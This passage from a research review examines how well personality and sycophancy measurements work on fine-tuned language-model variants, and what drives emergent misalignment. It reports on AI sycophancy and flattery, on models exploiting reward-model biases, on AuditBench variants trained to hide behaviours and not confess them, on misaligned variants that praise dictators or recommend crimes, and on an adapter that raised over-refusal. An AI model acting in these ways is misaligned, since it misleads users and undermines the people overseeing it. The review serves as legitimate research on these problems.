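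The method had mixed success on a model trained only on text from before 1930. When asked how to resist a distracting habit, the model answered differently as the scale of its conscientiousness-suppressing adapter increased. At 0, it gave general advice. At 1.5, it complained in the first person about being disturbed. At 2, its whole reply was "by not going back."

The adapters may also be larger than necessary. *Persona Cartography* trained them at rank 64 and then reduced their rank, and the trait effects remained strong even at rank 1. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix has the form baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, it adds the fixed direction b, scaled by aᵀx, to the output. This resembles steering, except that the amount added depends on the input.

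The adapters also worked on a model whose weights were only a quarter of the way from the pretrained version to the instruction-tuned one.

In the fifteen-turn test of openness, the effect of a system prompt faded and the effect of an adapter did not. This is weaker evidence for training than it seems, because activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a direction, was just as stable as the adapter, although its responses were slightly less coherent. Each condition also had only two runs of ten conversations, and the researchers had not matched the interventions for strength.

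### Training steps as a dose

Stopping the training early is another way to get a weaker trait. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B towards one pole of an MBTI dimension, such as extraversion, and saved the adapter after every training step. They measured each saved version's trait score with a questionnaire. The scores tended to rise during training but fluctuated locally. A later version sometimes scored lower than an earlier one, so the number of training steps is a poor measure of the trait's strength.

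Chen and Pan discarded versions from unstable stretches of training and kept a set with evenly spaced scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that mixes these versions to reach a requested score. The table compares results for their method and three alternatives, averaged over the eight poles.

| Method | Mean error (points out of 100) | Correlation between requested and actual score |
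|---|---|---|
| Best system prompt, on GPT-5 mini | 14.97 | .35 |
| One personality vector, scaled | 11.36 | .62 |
| Saved version closest to the target | 10.18 | .69 |
| Mixture of saved versions (Fusian) | 6.79 | .88 |

Scaling a single vector worked less well here than the Big Five adapter results might suggest, and for the intuition pole the correlation was slightly negative (−.15). This does not directly contradict *Persona Cartography*, because the training data, traits and questionnaire all differed.

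The score is also a questionable measure of trait strength. Chen and Pan give each non-neutral answer one or two points towards the pole it favours, and the score is the target pole's share of all points. A model that answered 49 of 50 items neutrally and strongly agreed with one extraverted item would therefore count as 100 percent extraverted. The reinforcement learning also rewards the mixture for its questionnaire score, which the model produces when told to act as a human taking an MBTI test. Adapters made this way could be useful for controlling how a model answers such a test, but they are a poor choice for finding out whether the questionnaire agrees with behaviour, because Chen and Pan also use the questionnaire to define the strength of the trait.

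### Side effects and the control adapter

The Big Five adapters also changed behaviour that their constitutions did not mention. Suppressing agreeableness made Llama comply more often with harmful requests. The constitution's definition of agreeableness includes altruism and concern for others, which may explain why suppressing it did not make the model less compliant. The agreeableness amplifier reduced compliance with disguised harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones. Combining it with the conscientiousness amplifier kept most of the benefit and largely avoided the extra refusals. A researcher who expects an agreeableness adapter to change only politeness will therefore miss some of its effects.

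The control adapter had side effects too. *Persona Cartography* measured how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly accused it of a mistake. The control changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Without a control, a researcher would probably have attributed the whole effect to agreeableness. The control also affected Gemma's frustration on impossible puzzles.

There are at least two possible reasons. The pipeline may change a model in some general way regardless of the constitution, or the control's constitution may itself create a persona, because telling a model never to vary in five traits is also an instruction about character. Training on pairs in which the teacher wrote both responses under identical instructions could help distinguish these explanations, since the pairs would contain no consistent difference in character for DPO to teach.

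The further evidence of a general pipeline effect from the weights is weaker than it looks. The researchers treated each adapter as one long vector, with the origin model at zero, and ran a principal component analysis on these eleven points. This method finds the directions in which the points vary, ordered from most variation to least. Eleven points can vary in at most ten such directions. On the tenth, all ten adapters lay together, apart from the origin model, as if they shared something from the pipeline.

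However, adapters that share nothing would produce the same pattern. Ten adapters of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would vary equally in nine directions. The tenth direction would run from the origin model through the adapters' average. All ten adapters would have the same value along it and only the origin model would differ, so its variance would be an eleventh of that in each of the other directions, making it the last component. The real adapters had roughly equal lengths, though they were not all at right angles. When the researchers shifted the adapters along this component to try to improve them, the adapters lost their traits. The control's behaviour is much better evidence that the pipeline has effects of its own.

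### Traits derived from a model's own conversations

The Big Five describe differences between people, and models may differ in other ways. *Persona Cartography* therefore also looked for traits without deciding in advance what they should be. Llama 3.1 8B held 2,500 conversations of fifteen turns each, covering 100 scenarios with 25 types of simulated user. After each conversation, it answered 72 questions that each offered two options. Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors:

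- Tone
- Initiative
- Didacticism
- Epistemic Caution

The questions within each factor were reasonably consistent, with Cronbach's alpha between .72 and .87, but the factors reappeared only partially with other models. Forcing a choice between two options prevents a model from agreeing with everything, though its answers could still be biased toward whichever option comes first.

Because these factors describe how one model's answers varied between conversations, a factor could reflect the simulated user or the scenario more than a lasting tendency of the model. To test whether a factor could serve as a trait, the researchers trained one adapter to amplify Initiative, the factor that explained the most variance, and another to suppress it. The amplifier raised Initiative. The suppressor was weaker and less selective, and both adapters lowered Epistemic Caution.

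If Initiative and Epistemic Caution were simply linked, raising Initiative and lowering it should have moved caution in opposite directions. Caution fell both times, so the cause is more likely something the two adapters share, such as the pipeline. Comparing the amplifier with the suppressor would remove much of this shared effect, but comparing either with the origin model would not.

### When the training includes self-description

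All ten Big Five adapters changed both the model's questionnaire answers and its judged behaviour. This is not clear evidence of convergent validity, because the training targeted both. Of the 12,000 texts in the last stage of Open Character Training, 10,000 are responses in which the model describes itself. *Persona Cartography* kept this stage, and its constitutions use the language of personality research. For example, one line for low conscientiousness has the assistant state that it scores low on the "self-efficacy facet". A questionnaire about organisation therefore partly tests recall in a model trained on thousands of its own texts about being disorganised.

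The last stage may also change how a model talks more than which traits it has. According to *Post draft*, this stage added a direction shared by all the project's adapters, which turned advice to the user into first-person speech in character. The stage added only weak trait content, although according to the wiki it made most behavioural shifts somewhat larger.

Researchers can reduce the problem by stopping after the preference stage and removing any pairs in which the teacher describes its own character. If the questionnaire answers still change, the model has probably generalised from how it behaves to how it describes itself, which is much closer to what a validation study needs. However, stopping early makes the trait less robust, since Maiya and colleagues found that variants without the last stage fell out of character more easily.

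Unintended effects can also help test whether a questionnaire measures a model's behaviour or only its recall of its constitution. Under the constitution for the extraversion amplifier, agreeableness does not vary, but in the wiki's data judged agreeableness rose by 39 percent of the available range. A model that only recalled its constitution would report no change in agreeableness. If the amplifier's questionnaire score for agreeableness rose along with its behaviour, that would be better evidence that the questionnaire measures behaviour than a rise in its extraversion score.

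## What does a model trained to be sycophantic actually learn?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. A model can accept a false claim that it could have corrected, drop a neutral position to endorse whatever the user believes, praise the user or the user's work more than either deserves, or avoid conflict by leaving out the flaw in a plan. A training set may demonstrate only one of these, and a variant trained on it won't necessarily learn the others.

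### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreement and praise have a common source inside the network. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, and kept only those the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise, which they added themselves. Repeating a wrong claim counted as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a right one as genuine agreement. Exaggerated praise of the user counted as sycophantic praise whatever the answer. For example, a reply that calls the user brilliant and agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 shows both sycophantic behaviours.

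The researchers computed a trait direction for each behaviour at every layer and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about .99 in layers 2 to 10. This fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below .2 at every layer.

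Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations of Qwen3-30B made the model accept more false claims, but its rates of genuine agreement and praise hardly changed. Adding the praise direction produced more praise and had little effect on agreement. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B.

A measure of sycophancy based on activations from an early layer would mostly detect agreement of any kind, so a model that often agrees with users because they are right would look sycophantic.

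However, sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in this study only in whether the user's claim is true, so the direction that separates them may partly represent falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't settle how that direction relates to honesty. They also varied praise and correctness independently, so their results can't show how often the two occur together in ordinary conversations. Two behaviours can have separate directions within a model and still be correlated across models, just as height and weight are distinct but correlated across people.

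### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement further, into agreement on facts and agreement on opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it as sycophantic or not. A human annotator agreed with 88 percent of the labels in a sample.

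The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers on activations) to recognise one kind of sycophantic reply, then tested them on both kinds. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, with .50 equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Facts to facts | Facts to opinions | Opinions to opinions | Opinions to facts |
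|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | .98 | .91 | .93 | .87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .91 | .61 | .92 | .70 |

A probe trained on one kind works almost as well on the other in Gemma, but loses much of its accuracy in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of .84 in Gemma and −.11 in Llama. Steering one kind with the other's direction worked well in Gemma but much less well in Llama.

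Factual and opinion prompts could differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which might also stop a probe from transferring, but this hardly explains why transfer failed only in Llama, since both models received prompts made in the same way. A greater weakness is that GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first message, so each model was giving up a position it had not taken itself.

If these results hold more widely, sycophancy is one trait in some origin models and two in others. Training Gemma to echo opinions might then also make it give way on facts, but the same training might have much less of this effect on Llama. This is a prediction, because Baez and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models.

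### Different reasons for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguished forms of sycophancy by the reason for agreeing. They wrote system prompts for three characters: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval and one that wants to avoid conflict. A Gemma 2 model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, once as each character and once with a neutral prompt.

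A language model judging the replies identified the correct condition in 57.8 percent of cases. It recognised the approval-seeker 72 percent of the time but the conflict-avoider only 18.7 percent, close to chance with five options. Probes on the model's activations separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

The probe may have reached that perfect score simply by detecting which system prompt the model had read, since the prompts differed between conditions. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without characters, using situations that create each kind of pressure, and probes reached 96.7 percent. But those situations also differ in wording. Transfer between the two set-ups is better evidence, because a probe that only recognised the system prompts could not transfer. Probes tested this way reached 81.7 percent after the researchers removed a constant difference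 between the set-ups.

Even so, the three characters shared a dominant sycophancy direction and differed only in smaller components. This result fits one tendency with several styles about as well as three separate tendencies. The case for treating agreement and praise as different traits is much stronger.

### Flattery and deference in AuditBench

The most direct way to make a sycophantic variant is to fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) did this as part of a suite of 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, built to test whether auditors can find hidden behaviours in a model. The suite covers 14 behaviours, and researchers instilled each one in some variants by fine-tuning on chats that show it and in others by synthetic document fine-tuning. Each of these 28 combinations of behaviour and method comes in two versions, which differ in how they were later trained not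 to confess the behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a flattery variant that consistently praises users in ways that suit the context, and a deference variant that agrees with users despite their mistakes, including serious ones. These two forms of sycophancy correspond closely to the praise and sycophantic agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues separated. The suite also includes variants that promote themselves or encourage users to become emotionally attached to them.

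AuditBench is useful for studying the validity of questionnaires because its flattery and deference variants come from the same origin model and similar training. A researcher can check whether training for flattery changes scores on a flattery questionnaire more than training for deference does. Comparing variants trained on chats with variants trained on documents can also show whether the scores reflect the behaviour or only that the model has read about it.

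But the suite provides little trait variance for any one behaviour. Only four of the 56 variants were trained to flatter. A correlation between two measures of flattery across all 56 would depend heavily on those four, and could be high even if neither measure distinguished mild flattery from strong. Scaling the adapters would give intermediate levels of flattery.

### Pleasing a reward model

Another kind of variant is sycophantic towards the system that trains it. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism with this tendency. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

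Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to responses that contain numbers with unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations or reminders to vote. For each of a set of ordinary requests, the researchers then sampled several responses and scored each one by how many relevant biases it exploited. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring responses to the lowest-scoring ones. They left five biases out of this second stage, so the model was trained on descriptions of those five but never trained to act on them.

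After DPO, the model exploited both the biases it had been trained to exploit and the five it had only seen described. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses did not generalise in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the DPO model had acquired an objective of pleasing reward models.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to do whatever the documents listed, which included the five held-out biases. The original organism gives better evidence of a general objective, because it also exploited biases that researchers introduced only at test time. In the replication, one internal feature was active while the model exploited several different biases, but in the original Llama the same feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text.

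What the model learned has little to do with pleasing users. In one conversation, a user asked it to explain a topic such as photosynthesis, and it added a recommendation to watch documentaries. When asked about its hidden goal, it mentioned that July has 31.0 days. A user would probably find this behavior odd rather than flattering. If a sycophancy questionnaire gave this variant the same score as its origin model, that would not be evidence against the questionnaire.

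### Documents about agreeable assistants

The third kind of variant is for testing how far a narrowly trained behaviour spreads. In *Spillover Model Organisms*, cds-jb, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released 2,783 rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B. Each adapter was trained on 48 synthetic documents to produce one behaviour in a narrow domain. Most of these behaviours are unrelated to sycophancy, such as classifying octopuses as mammals.

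The sycophancy adapter, which cds-jb, in *Spillover model organism*, describes separately, learned from documents about an AI that agrees with any opinion a user states. Its creator expected the effect to weaken over five further steps:

1. Praising a weak idea
2. Hiding problems with a plan
3. Agreeing with a false claim
4. Encouraging a self-destructive choice
5. Helping with a request that could harm others

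To measure the spread, cds-jb used 907 statements at various distances from the trained topic and recorded how likely the model was to choose the answer that fits the behaviour. The probability averaged .30 overall, .15 for statements close to the topic and .03 for those far from it, so statements at intermediate distances must have averaged more than .30. The behaviour was supposed to fade with distance, but it was stronger at intermediate distances than close to the topic. Another adapter in the collection came closer to the expected pattern, with .76 near its topic and .13 far from it.

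One possible reason is that the five steps place different forms of sycophancy on a single line. If praise and factual agreement have largely separate directions, distance from the trained topic may say little about which of them will change. The figures also don't subtract the probability that unmodified Qwen would choose the same answer, so part of the .30 may not come from the training at all. (The accompanying dataset does include this comparison.)

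The adapter may also have learned to endorse sycophancy rather than to act sycophantically. Its documents describe an agreeable AI, its stated behaviour is to endorse telling users what they want to hear, and the test uses forced choices instead of conversations. A model could choose answers that favour flattery in such a test and still correct a user's mistake. The measured spread is therefore closer to self-report than to observed behaviour.

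### The same training can have very different effects

Even when researchers train for one well-defined form of sycophancy, the strength of the result varies. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained sycophantic variants of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used only about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user's answer was always correct and the assistant confirmed it. They then gave each variant problems that the user had answered wrongly and counted how often it agreed.

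Africa and Mani found that the variants accepted the wrong answer in 77.6 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. One standard deviation above the mean would be 106 percent, which is impossible, so the scores must be lopsided. For example, if three quarters of the variants agreed 94 percent of the time and the rest 28 percent, the mean and spread would be almost exactly the same. The spread includes differences between repeated training runs as well as between models, and the published summary doesn't separate them.

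The training examples may explain part of this variation. A model can fit them perfectly by learning to confirm only correct answers or by learning to confirm every answer. Nothing in the data favours either rule, so which one a model learns probably depends on the origin model and on chance. The same researchers also trained variants to cheat on tests, using about 1,000 examples that showed the cheating directly. Those variants cheated at a similar average rate, 76.1 percent, but with a standard deviation of only 12.9 points.

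The effect of further training also depended on the origin model. Africa and Mani applied several forms of consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. This training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in variants of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in variants of the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani attribute this stability to the instruction-tuned model's earlier training. Alternatively, its variants may already have agreed so often that their sycophancy had little room to increase.

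The true spread in the first stage is probably larger than 28.5 points, because Africa and Mani excluded runs in which training failed to produce the behaviour. That was reasonable because they were studying what happens to sycophancy that is already there, but a study of whether measurements agree should keep the failed runs. If a variant's behaviour did not change, its score on a good questionnaire should not change either, and a score that rises anyway probably reflects some other effect of the training.

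Training that works robustly on one origin model may not work as well on another. *AuditBench* reports that its training succeeded robustly for all 14 behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* later screened 13 AuditBench variants on Qwen3-14B using preregistered criteria. To pass, a variant had to show its behaviour cleanly and far more often than unmodified Qwen, and only seven did. The two results don't contradict each other, because the evaluations used different models and standards, but researchers can't assume that a variant has the trait it is named after.

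### When two sound measurements disagree

In the flattery example at the start, training raised the share of sycophantic replies from 12 to 71 percent. Suppose half of the 200 test conversations involved a weak poem and half a wrong answer. A variant trained on praise might flatter the poet 98 times and accept the wrong answer 44 times, for a total of 71 percent. A variant trained to defer to users on facts could reach the same total with the two numbers reversed.

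A questionnaire about praising poor work should give the first variant a much higher score than the second, while a test of factual capitulation should rank them the other way round. Both measurements would be right, but a researcher who treated them as measures of one trait would wrongly conclude that at least one was faulty. They would fail to converge for the third reason Campbell and Fiske give, which is that the trait is not a single thing.

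The choice of variants can even determine the correlation. Imagine that training on either form raises it from 15 to 90 percent and leaves the other at 15, and that both measurements are perfect. With equal numbers of variants in each group, the correlation between praise and capitulation would be:

| Groups in the study | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Untrained, trained on both forms | +1.00 |
| Untrained, trained on praise only, trained on capitulation only | −.50 |
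| All four groups | .00 |

The models in these three studies would work in exactly the same way. Only the researchers' choice of training sets differs.

Real training is unlikely to keep the forms this separate. Africa and Mani found a rigid template of validation and praise in sycophantic outputs, although the training problems were only about confirming answers. A researcher therefore has to measure how much each form changed in each variant. The matrix should list praise and capitulation as separate traits, so that a questionnaire about praise is compared first with praise in conversation. To support a claim about sycophancy in general, the researcher would also need to train variants on one form and show that the others increase without being in the training data.

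## Why does training on a narrow task shift a model's broader dispositions?

Training a model on one form of sycophancy may leave the other forms unchanged, but narrow training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the data. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful or flawed examples in one domain gives malicious answers in many others.

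### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which a user wants help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes. Experts had failed to predict this in a preregistered survey, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites this failure as a sign of how poorly researchers understand generalisation.

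A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even this model therefore answered most questions acceptably, and the better-known 20 percent figure comes from the questions that showed the strongest effect.

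The most informative control used the same vulnerable code but had the user request it for a security course. Broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the effect depends on whether the user wanted the flaw, not just on the code being vulnerable. Programming data in general is not the cause either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated both secure and insecure answers to the original requests, and only the insecure ones made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

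### Cleaner versions

Training on insecure code produces the trait at low rates, and the variants are sometimes incoherent or answer ordinary questions with code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) replaced the code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, financial risks and extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters trained this way could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of its answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to produce it.

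Wang and colleagues extended the list to eight domains, including car maintenance, law and mathematics. For each, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A variant trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obvious errors also taught the model to give absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent.

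### Do all these variants change in the same direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common internal cause. They computed a trait direction for misalignment from one variant's activations. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from variants trained on other datasets made them more aligned. If the variants share one such direction, different harmful datasets should produce much the same disposition, and a measure of misalignment derived from one variant should work on the others.

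Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this depends on the format of the training data. The three advice datasets all consist of people asking for recommendations. When Li and colleagues compared variants trained on other formats, the directions often had little in common:

| Origin model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
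| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | .80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | .46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −.12 |

Training on insecure code produces fewer misaligned answers, so its direction may be a noisier estimate. Li and colleagues removed directions from the Olmo variant trained on medical advice. Removing the variant's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent, a difference that noise doesn't easily explain.

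A shared direction describes variants trained on similar advice well, but researchers can't assume that it extends to all misaligned variants. There is some evidence that it does. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained probes to detect harmful behaviour in one variant's activations, and the probes worked well on variants trained on other datasets, including insecure code. However, such a probe may only detect that an answer has harmful content, which the origin model could probably represent too, so this result doesn't show that the same internal change made each variant produce such answers.

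### Persona features

Finding a direction that causes misalignment leaves open why training on bad car advice would strengthen that direction. Wang and colleagues investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 with the largest increases, and steered GPT-4o with each to find the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

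The strongest feature was named "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the variants away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned variant in the main experiments from every aligned one.

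Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes that advice more probable, and it can do this by strengthening a persona that tends to give bad advice. The persona's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features in aligned models raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent. The harmful training also weakened features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to its earlier work, OpenAI re-aligned variants by reactivating some of the features that training had weakened. Many of the features that worked best had little effect when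 suppressed in the original model. Losing the assistant's usual character may therefore help maintain misalignment without being enough to cause it.

Nadaf tested whether the structure behind this shift exists before fine-tuning. He gave unmodified Qwen2.5 14B the same response under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. He derived a small set of shared directions from such differences in four domains. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced later misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

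This is good causal evidence that such directions can produce the behaviour, though only in one model. The prevention result can't show that the directions are responsible for the spread in particular, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, which left no narrow behaviour to spread.

Persona features also leave much of the variation between variants unexplained. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more crimes but did not increase its factual errors. Each dataset produced a different mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

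### The persona selection account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a general account of how chat models learn. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so one can predict the effect of training on a response by asking what sort of character would give it.

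This can be written as Bayes' rule, where c is a character, x the prompt and y the response:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Suppose a competent, honest assistant puts a security flaw in 1 of every 100 programs, and a saboteur puts one in 80 of every 100. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by 80. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it almost every time, so the example provides almost no evidence about which of them wrote it. The account therefore explains the security-course control very well, which a theory based only on the content of the code could not do.

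It is much less clear why training should favor the saboteur over other characters. A careless programmer might also leave flaws in 80 of 100 programs, but carelessness doesn't lead people to praise dictators. The training data would fit the saboteur and the careless programmer equally well, so the outcome would depend on P(c), which nobody has measured. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

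The prediction about intent also did less well when Nadaf tested it on Qwen2.5 14B. He calculated the first update that training would make to the model's weights and found that insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the same code written for teaching, as predicted. But after 375 training steps, variants trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for variants trained on the teaching version. These low rates make the comparison imprecise, but we can't assume that the control that worked in GPT-4o will work in a smaller model.

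Results on format are mixed for the persona selection account. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, while training on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a similar contrast by putting harmful text in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it. In an audited sample, a model judge found broad misalignment in 26 to 28 percent of outputs when the text appeared as demonstrations and in none when it appeared as a document. Persona selection can explain both findings, because a document written by someone else is weak evidence about the Assistant's character. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, who rewrote bad advice as code. The code versions caused only about half as much misalignment on average, even though the content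 was the same and the assistant still supplied it.

The account also doesn't predict how consistent the new persona will be. Weckauff and colleagues found that some harmful variants describe themselves as misaligned and others as aligned, depending on the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. If so, treating a variant as the same actor in a new role would overlook that damage.

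### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that researchers don't need personas to predict where misalignment will appear. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the origin model's activations. After training, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −.07 for the origin models, so the closer prompts had little tendency to draw more harmful answers before training.

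These correlations overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues computed them on averages of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to answer badly. The relationship still held for insecure code, where the closest prompts were not the most open-ended.

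Li and colleagues found that models they had told to be evil did not show the same pattern, with an average correlation of −.08, and concluded that emergent misalignment is not a change to an evil persona. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but the correlations for individual models ranged from −.66 for Olmo to +.69 for Gemma. A persona could also be active only in some contexts, in which case distance would predict where it appears. Distance alone also doesn't explain why malice spreads, rather than just a habit of giving bad medical advice.

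### Why a model doesn't learn only the narrow task

A model trained on bad medical advice could, in principle, learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes attempts to train such a model. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. When good advice from other domains was added, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data harmful, and when general misalignment reached zero, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

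What worked was an explicit penalty for changing anything else:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ · KL divergence on other domains

The KL divergence measures how far the variant's token probabilities move from the origin model's, and λ sets how much this divergence counts in training. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

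The researchers compared the two solutions in two ways. They rescaled each set of trained weights and found that the general solution fitted the medical data better, and with a smaller change to the model. They also disturbed the weights according to

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where x is the trained change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

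Surprisingly, a generally malicious model is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrow one. In the comments, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first recognise medical questions, and that occasional failures to do so add heavily to its training loss. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the training answer. In a simplified example, a general model that always gives the answer a probability of .60 has a loss of .51. A narrow model that gives it .90 in nine cases out of ten, but .01 in the tenth, has a higher average probability but also a higher loss, .56. Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare. The researchers had not tested the explanation.

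A different comment pointed to how the data came about. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short system prompt that asked for subtle misalignment, and learning the equivalent of that prompt may be easier than learning a rule with a condition. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model wrote its own answers and a grader only scored them. (Misalignment that arises from cheating during a developer's ordinary reinforcement learning is a related but separate case.)

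This work explains why training favors the broad solution once a model has an efficient representation of misalignment, but not why models develop that representation. The tests also concern harmful advice, so they don't show that a general tendency to flatter is easier to learn than flattery about poems.

### How much of the effect is misalignment?

Some of the measured effect may come from fine-tuning in general. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on a dataset of aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) met the usual definition of misalignment, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) after training on a dataset of scatological preferences.

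These rates are similar to some reported for insecure code, but about 24 percent of the aesthetic model's 1,200 answers and 13 percent of the other model's 1,200 were incoherent. The best medical variants were 99 percent coherent. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, misalignment also rose with incoherence, and it fell below 1 percent once they limited incoherence. A damaged model can therefore produce some misaligned answers, but damage is a poor explanation for a coherent variant that gives them 40 percent of the time.

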